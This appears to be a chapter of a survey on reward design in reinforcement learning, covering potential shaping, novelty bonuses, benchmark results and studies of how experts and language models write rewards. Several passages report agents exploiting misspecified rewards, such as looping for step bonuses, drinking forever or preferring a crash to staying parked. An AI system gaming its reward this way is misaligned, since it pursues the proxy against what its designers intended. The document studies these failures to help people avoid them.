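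The second is to cap every value at βṼ. If the cap for one branch of a maze is 0.3 and the agent already knows a route worth 0.5, it doesn't need to explore that branch. In Gupta and colleagues' example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good estimate lets it skip the half without the goal.

The main theorem bounds the regret, the total return that the agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. One part of the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other part grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for the original algorithm, but counts only the states that the estimate couldn't rule out.

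Unlike potential shaping, this method never adds the estimate to the reward, and it lacks the same protection against errors. If the cap is below the true value of the best branch, the agent may never take that branch. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to find a suitable β during training. They also observe that practitioners rarely use potential shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may change the goal.

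Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, points out that the earlier analysis assumes a sufficiently accurate estimate, and looks for a principled way to learn one. Devidze shows a limit to what learning can do. In a chain task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂, an agent with only the original reward needs at least 2^n₁ − 1 samples on average, which is more than a million when both numbers are 20. An added reward that the agent learns from its own experience gives it the optimal policy right after the first success, but it still has to find that success by chance. A novelty bonus alone reduces the number of samples to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 840 in the same example, and combining the bonus with the learned reward reduces it to at most 42.

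### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential changes as the agent gathers experience, and Wiewiora's equivalence then breaks down, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes. The guarantee itself survives. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, make the potential depend on time as well:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. Each potential still appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes to minus the potential of the first state at the start of the episode. The potential doesn't have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials that never did. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, use a related construction to convert novelty bonuses into a form that doesn't change the optimal policies.

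A designer can therefore use a potential from an unreliable source without risk of changing the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, take theirs from a vision-language model. The model receives two camera images and a sentence describing the goal, and picks the image that is closer to it, rather than writing reward code as language models do in other systems. A network learns to give higher scores to the preferred images. Müller and Kudenko map the scores to between 0 and 0.9 and use them as the potential. The upper limit keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal is still rewarded, unlike in the corridor with potentials of 0 to 3. Whenever the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience.

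The experiments used Soft Actor-Critic on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave door, with five runs per setting. Shaping improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. An earlier method that adds the network's score directly to the reward did about as well as shaping on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

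The vision-language models were small, and their judgements were often poor. They were right 59 per cent of the time on pressing a button, but only about 48 per cent of the time on opening a drawer and opening a door, the two tasks with only slight gains. Always choosing the second image would have done at least as well on those two tasks, and the models did choose it far too often.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much accuracy matters by replacing the model with correct labels for the door task and flipping a chosen share of them, with 20 runs per setting. Agents learned faster when the labels were more accurate. When most labels were wrong, agents started out slower than with the sparse reward, but they learned the task even when every label was wrong and eventually did better than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suspect that any changing potential makes the agent explore more.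 If so, some of the gain in the other experiments may come from extra exploration rather than from the accuracy of the model's labels.

Some methods that use a "potential" can still change the goal. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) compute a potential in about 5 milliseconds per image using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They report faster learning and higher success rates on robot tasks than with hand-made rewards alone. But they also add a bonus that depends on the potential itself and switches on near the goal. With their default settings, a robot that stays where the potential is 0.7 earns a bonus of 0.25 on every step. At γ = 0.99, collecting this bonus forever is worth 25, so if success ends the episode, a robot could do better by stopping just short of the goal.

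## Can a bonus for novelty make up for rare rewards?

Shaping rewards help only if the designer has some idea of where the goal lies. A novelty bonus doesn't require this. The agent rewards itself for reaching situations it has rarely seen, and may come across the task's own reward on the way. At each step it learns from

r + βb

where r is the task reward, b is the bonus and β is a weight that the designer chooses. Such a bonus worked well in Devidze's chain task, but in larger environments it is harder to tell what is new, and to choose β so that the agent still pursues the task.

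### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The formula uses a square root because the error of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that a bonus of at most β/N, which shrinks faster, can't guarantee near-optimal learning.

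Exact counts are little use in a video game, because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate the count with a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

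N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.28, the pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.72/0.03 = 6. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the pseudo-count is only 1, because a familiar screen would have changed the model less. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above 0 if it resembles earlier ones.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near 0 and grew in step with the number of crossings, but stayed well below it. Their agents received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 when N̂ is 1 and 0.005 when N̂ is 100.

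### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

A network trained on the agent's experience predicts well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, so its error can also serve as a bonus. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) rewards the agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. Predicting every pixel would be a poor choice, because the agent could never exactly predict how leaves move in a breeze and would stay curious about them even though they don't affect it.

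Their method first turns each image s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called features. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training the features for this purpose gives them a reason to represent whatever the agent's actions change, but no reason to represent the leaves. A forward model then uses φ(s) and the action to predict the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is the squared error of this prediction, times a constant:

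b = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms in the 3D game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. They used A3C, a version of advantage actor-critic that runs many copies of the game at once, and did only three runs per setting. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C never learned the task alone but learned it in every run with the bonus. At 350 steps, A3C with the bonus reached a perfect score in two of the three runs, while a bonus based on pixel errors failed. As a control, they replaced the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest even at 270 steps, so the benefit didn't come from simply adding noise to the reward.

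Random network distillation (RND), from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, uses a simpler prediction problem. A target network f has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to produce the same outputs as the target. The bonus is

b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target network's outputs have no meaning, but the predictor network can match them only on screens similar to those it has trained on. Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for a screen and the untrained predictor outputs (0.9, −0.4). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the predictor outputs (0.4, −1.1) after many visits to that screen, the bonus falls to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

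In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible screen, and then nothing would count as new. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The error on that digit fell as the number of examples grew, so the predictor hadn't learned to copy the target everywhere.

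### The record on Montezuma's Revenge

Most of these methods became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the game's first reward, a key, the player has to use several ladders, jump to a pole and a platform, and avoid an enemy. The first level has 24 rooms.

| Year | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN with occasional random actions | 0 |
| 2016 | DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,700 on average, 6,600 in the best run |
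| 2018 | PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| 2018 | PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | About 400,000 |
| 2020 | Agent57 | Above the human benchmark, about 4,750 |

DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames of play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With pseudo-counts, it learned to visit 15 rooms within 50 million frames. But some of the later progress came without better bonuses. Burda and colleagues note that by 2018 several agents without any special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500.

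RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run completed the level and scored 17,500. Two changes besides the novelty bonus probably contributed to these results. RND trained on 1.97 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent, and raising the discount factor for the game's own rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved its results.

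RND rarely completed the level because the last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must leave two easier doors closed to save keys for the last room. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus for saving the keys is too small to offset those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

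Go-Explore instead stores the states it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original version could return by restoring a saved state of the simulator, so the agent didn't lose its progress when it made a mistake. Its score in the table therefore isn't directly comparable with the others. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) classes Go-Explore with methods that rely on hand-crafted features, knowledge of the game or privileged pre-training.

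An agent may have to cross familiar rooms to reach a new one, but bonuses like RND's fade in those rooms for good. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, therefore combine novelty within an episode with novelty over the whole of training:

b = b_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor compares the current observation with its nearest neighbours in a memory of recent experience. It shrinks quickly during an episode, but a new episode restores it. The second factor uses α, a measure of long-term novelty from RND, and can multiply the bonus by up to 5. Once a room is familiar, this factor falls to 1 instead of 0, so the agent still gets a bonus for visiting the room once per episode. *Never Give Up* reports a mean score of 8,400 on Pitfall!, a game where RND had scored −3.

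Never Give Up trains a family of policies, from purely task-driven to very exploratory, by varying β, and gives each the same share of the playing time. This worked badly on some games. On Surround it did about as well as random play, although R2D2, the agent it was built on, achieved the best possible score. Agent57 adds a simple algorithm that tries the policies and chooses those with the highest game scores more and more often. It also varies the discount factor and learns the values of the bonus and the task reward with separate networks. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

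Agent57 needed an enormous amount of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 on the game Alien after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper's agent, MEME, scored 83,683 after a billion frames.

### Agents with no task reward at all

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity on its own in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward, and used the game score only for evaluation. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will score well even if the score is not used in training.

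Agents beat random play in 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent with features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as the agent hits them, so a curious agent earns points as a side effect. Losing brings back the familiar opening screen, so the agent learns to avoid losing. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down.

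In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a weak baseline. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Warehouses and chemical plants aren't designed that way, so these results are weak evidence of how well curiosity would work for a robot there.

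### The noisy television

If the bonus is based on prediction error, the agent can keep collecting it from truly random outcomes without learning anything, because the error never goes away. The standard example is a television that shows unpredictable images.

Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin whose result its features record as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip, however long the agent trains. Even a much smaller permanent bonus can keep the agent from seeking a distant reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus received at every step is worth 100 times its per-step size, while a reward of 1 that is 350 steps away is worth only about 0.03. A permanent bonus of more than 0.0003 per step, after weighting by β, is therefore enough to make staying put the better choice.

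In the large-scale study, PPO alone never found the goal in a maze, but agents with added curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random, slowed their learning drastically, although some still learned the task after much longer training.

The problem also arises without a television. The RND experiments used "sticky" actions, so the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400. It learned to move back and forth between two rooms because it couldn't tell whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

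Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Rewarding progress: the agent earns the reduction in its prediction error instead of the error itself. Noise then earns nothing in the long run because the predictions don't improve. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute this, and Burda and colleagues describe such methods as expensive and hard to scale.
- Ignoring what the agent can't influence: when Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the image with white noise, their agent still achieved a perfect score at 270 steps, while the agent with pixel errors did much worse. But inverse-model features didn't protect the agent from the television in the maze, probably because its own actions changed the channel.
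- Asking a question with a fixed answer: in RND, the target network always gives the same output for the same screen. In the coin example, the predictor can learn the output for heads and the output for tails, so both errors fall towards 0. A television with a few channels should lose its appeal in the same way. White noise is harder, because every image is new and the bonus fades only if the predictor generalises across them.

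Language models could run into a similar problem with their own writing. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths question. Long solutions almost never match word for word, so counting whole solutions would treat a new phrasing as if it were a new idea. A bonus for prediction error could reward gibberish, since the model controls how unpredictable its text is. Counting only the final answers avoids both problems. With β = 0.5, an answer would earn a bonus of 0.5 the first time and 0.05 the hundredth. But the model can always try another wrong number, so β would have to stay below 1 to keep a new wrong answer from earning more than a familiar correct one.

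### Do the gains extend beyond one game?

The agents in the Montezuma's Revenge record differ in their learning algorithms and amounts of training as well as their bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved DQN. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual, then tested them on 60 Atari games with 200 million frames of training.

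On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two older kinds of pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the standard method of taking occasional random actions. On six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and on one of them, Gravitar, the standard method did significantly better.

Across all 60 games, gains in some were offset by losses in others. For example, after 50 million frames, one pseudo-count bonus had raised the score on Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228, but lowered it on Robotank from 62 to 5 and on Elevator Action from 55,982 to 0. Only Noisy Networks, which adds learned noise to the agent's weights instead of a bonus to its reward, improved results across the whole set.

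Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether different tuning or longer training would improve the bonuses' results. Retuning RND and one of the pseudo-counts on five other games helped little outside those games. When they extended training to a billion frames, the only benefit among the games with sparse rewards was for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that Rainbow may already get much of what a bonus offers by replaying surprising experiences more often.

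The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full RND method. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the work, notes that its RND agent lacked other techniques that were critical to the original results. The agent also used a discount factor of 0.99, while Burda and colleagues had done much better with 0.999. Agent57 later succeeded on all 57 games with a bonus partly based on RND, but it could choose a different β for each game. This suggests that a fixed β explains some of the losses, though Agent57 also had far more training and many other improvements.

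### Weighing the bonus against the task

Novelty bonuses have no natural unit, so the coefficient β has to scale them to the task reward. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the best β on Montezuma's Revenge ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts, a factor of 2,000. For the other pseudo-count, the best β was 0.0005 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.0001 when they tuned it on five other games.

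The size of a prediction error also differs between games and changes during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the RND bonus by a running standard deviation of its returns. They clip the game's rewards to between −1 and 1 and give them twice the weight of the bonus. They also normalise the images, because a target network with fixed weights can't adapt to their scale. If the images vary too little, the target's outputs will be almost the same for every image and carry little information about novelty.

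Even with a good β, the sum of a frequent bonus and a rare reward may be hard for one value network to learn. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that Never Give Up could be unstable when the two differed in scale and sparsity. Agent57's two networks can each adapt to one of these signals, and the agent adds their estimates using the current β. In the RND experiments, separate estimates brought no benefit when both the bonus and the task reward stopped at the end of an episode. But they also let the agent keep counting future bonuses past the end of an episode, which led it to explore more rooms.

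A novelty bonus should fade once the agent has explored enough, but it may fade too early. Pathak and colleagues first trained an agent on level 1 of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity alone. On level 3, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more training on that level. During that training, the agent got stuck at a difficult point, the bonus fell almost to zero, and the agent's policy slowly deteriorated.

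*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two serious drawbacks of RND, this loss of signal and the method's dependence on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed output with a sample from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks.

A bonus that doesn't fade can change the agent's final behavior. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often began taking risks, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

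### Removing the bonus's effect on the goal

Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 to turn the bonus into a form of potential shaping, which should prevent such behaviour. A bonus usually isn't a difference between the potentials of two states, so different routes can earn different totals. One solution is to record the bonuses in each episode and subtract them all on the last step. To allow for discounting, the designer first divides each bonus by γ once for every step since the agent received it.

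Suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode lasts three steps, with bonuses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The last step then has a penalty of 0.5/0.81 + 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.84. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is worth 0.68, the same as the bonuses. Every episode therefore has the same return as without bonuses, so the ranking of policies can't change.

The bonus can still encourage exploration until the agent learns about the penalty. An agent that fully anticipated the penalty would gain nothing by seeking novelty. The penalty can also exceed a typical success reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at the start of a 500-step episode adds about 1.5 to the penalty at the end. The critic may predict this penalty poorly because the penalty depends on the whole episode, not just the final state.

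Zhang and colleagues note that methods of this kind still trade off theoretical guarantees against practical performance. Never Give Up and Agent57 instead avoid the problem by including policies with little or no weight on the bonus. These policies can learn from the experience that the more exploratory policies collect, and the designer can use a task-driven policy after training.

A novelty bonus is unsuitable in some settings. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, design rewards for choosing treatments in intensive care from existing patient records. The agent can't try new treatments, and untested choices could harm patients. Their reward therefore discourages uncertainty instead of rewarding it, by giving less credit when the measurements of a patient's condition are out of date.

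## How well do people and language models design rewards?

Designers often guess some numbers for a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. Few derive a potential or a novelty bonus from theory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then tested how well trial and error works.

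### Thousands of rewards for one task

Their test task, Hungry-Thirsty, puts an agent on a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

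A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The score corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues call this reward sparse. That is true for an untrained agent, which rarely eats, but a good agent earns 1 on many steps.

They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the functions by the agents' total score during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, the correlation was 0.11, which means a random pair of reward functions was in the same order in both rankings only about 56 per cent of the time. Between different discount factors, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.12.

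Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. The correlation between PPO and A2C was 0.25, and no other pair had a correlation above 0.13. A reward function that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting the reward.

Some of this disagreement is expected. A new discount factor can change which policy is optimal, and averages over ten agents are noisy, which lowers any correlation. But changing the learning rate does not change which policy is optimal, and the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8 but only about 6 at γ = 0.99. The constant offset may explain this case, since a reward of −1 on nearly every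 step adds about −5 to all values at γ = 0.8 and about −100 at γ = 0.99.

### What thirty experts submitted

For the user study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty, and those with the ten best agents earned a bonus. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. All the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward.

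Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so that a weak learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. For 53 per cent of participants, this policy scored worse in at least one layout than the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with any of the three. By this criterion, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68 per cent) overfit. The criterion is easy to meet, because the margin was only four steps per episode and one algorithm was enough. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11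 of 24 participants (46 per cent) counted as overfitting.

### Scoring single steps instead of the sum

The experts' spoken comments suggest why so many rewards failed. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, but 83 per cent of the experts set each reward by judging how good it was to be in that situation, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

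A simplified version shows why. Suppose the food is five steps from the water and the agent always becomes thirsty again ten steps after drinking. A round trip then takes 16 steps: five walking to the food, five eating, five returning while hungry and thirsty, and one drinking. Without discounting, the agent earns 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 5 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.8 per trip. An agent that stays at the water for 16 steps earns 16 × 0.3 = 4.8.

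| Reward function | Round trip | Staying at the water |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Same order, other sizes: [−0.2, 0.1, 0, 1] | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| The score itself: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 5 | 0 |

The rewards in the second row put the four situations in the same order as the participant's did, but make the round trip worthwhile. The mistake is therefore in the relative scale of the rewards, which nobody can judge by considering one step at a time. Knowing about the problem isn't always enough to avoid it. Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a function that gave 0.5 in that state.

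The overall scale probably also caused problems. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, a variant of DQN, the earlier reward produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode and the submitted one about 0.2. The submitted values divided by 100 are −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, which are close to the earlier ones, so the hundredfold increase is the most likely cause of the drop. But the proportions also changed slightly, and the study didn't test the two changes separately.

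The two-valued reward [0, 0, 1, 1] did best of the 107 rewards with both PPO and A2C, but not with DDQN or Q-learning. This is some evidence that simple rewards can be good for learning when the task is easy enough for the agent to find food by chance. Booth and colleagues did not test whether experts make fewer mistakes when limited to two values. Experts could still make mistakes under that limit, since [0, 1, 0, 1] also makes drinking forever the best policy.

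### Published rewards for self-driving cars

The same mistake appears in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten of them closely, and proposed eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

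| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, with no guarantee that the goal stays the same |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that everyone considers worse |
| Risk | A higher tolerance for crashes than people have |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises their return |
| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward for something that matters, such as passengers' comfort |
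| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward whose only purpose is to help one algorithm |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, the length of a step or when an episode ends |

The rewards in at least 13 of the 19 papers were shaped. None of the eight shaped rewards in the closely studied papers had the kind of guarantee that potential shaping provides. All eight research groups that described their design process used trial and error.

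For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine papers gave enough detail to compute both returns, and in seven of them the crash had the higher one. Knox explains this in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for a crash, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. Knox also quotes a published reward of (v − 40)/40 per step, where v is the speed in km/h, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h, the car earns 1 per step, so ten steps offset a collision.

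The third check finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, that risk is one in six. An agent that maximises expected return would therefore choose to drive even if almost one in six trips ended in a crash.

None of the nine published rewards required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, driving was worthwhile at 2,000 times that group's crash rate. That group's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

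A realistic crash penalty can stop an agent that drives badly from ever practising, as with the delivery robot earlier. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward but training with a smaller penalty that gradually rises to the realistic one. Automatic rescaling can also undo a careful choice of penalty. In Knox's example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, driving becomes worthwhile at any crash risk below 50 per cent.

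*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can search by hand for every undesired behaviour a driving reward might encourage, and calls for automatic tests.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do some of this design work. In 2024, a system called Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code for simulated robots. It tested hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations and used evolutionary search to improve on them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the results of Eureka and a similar system impressive, but says they reveal little about why such rewards fail.

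Wang and colleagues studied the failures on MiniGrid tasks with sparse rewards, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. A language model, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the added reward from a description of the task. Some of the reward functions misused the programming interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Others gave bonuses that outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. One of these gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as the highest possible reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. Less often, the bonuses were too small to help.

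To repair such rewards, Wang and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500 episodes and checked the results against simple rules. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent triggered a warning about reward hacking. The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

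| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | After diagnosis and revision | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most where the sparse reward failed and the task had clear intermediate steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

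The diagnosis itself may have contributed little to the improvement. The prompts for revision also contained a general list of common failures, which the prompts for the first attempt lacked. With this list and the training results but no specific warnings, the model still reached 87.6 per cent on DoorKey and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor. Without the list or the warnings, it reached 68.6 and 11.5 per cent.

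In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface from the start. After correction for multiple tests, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent. A simple search did about as well as diagnosis for the same amount of training. It wrote two candidates, kept the better one and revised it twice without warnings.

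The rules also failed outside sparse tasks. Simulated running robots have dense rewards and no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The model removed useful parts of its reward in response. On Hopper, this produced an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the standard reward with the same number of episodes.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

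Training an agent is a slow way to discover a bad reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a cheaper test, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and a program checks whether the reward function gives the preferred one a higher return. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's rank correlation:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

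P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

The driving reward gives returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of crashing and a 90 per cent chance of success therefore has an expected return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a careful person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

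A reward with few values produces more ties. If the car gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise, staying parked and crashing both return 0. Without the gamble, two pairs agree and one is tied, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It is below 1 because the person cares whether the car stays parked or crashes, but the reward is the same for both. If the person cared only about arriving, the coefficient would be 1.

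Muslimani and colleagues proved that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. They also proved that potential shaping doesn't change it if the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient therefore measures whether a reward describes the right goal, but not whether the reward is too large, too small or too rare for an algorithm to learn from.

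In one study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they had only the numbers, and 93 per cent when they also had the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it was more reliable than a real person's judgement might be.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where suitable weights differ greatly in size. Agents landed on the target 63 per cent of the time with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient, and 20 per cent with rewards from the five who didn't. Both averages are very uncertain because there were so few people. Those who saw the coefficient still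 made 44 adjustments on average, and agents using the game's standard reward landed on the target 100 per cent of the time.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted success only above a certain number of comparisons, and that its own design runs, with at most 40, had probably collected too few.

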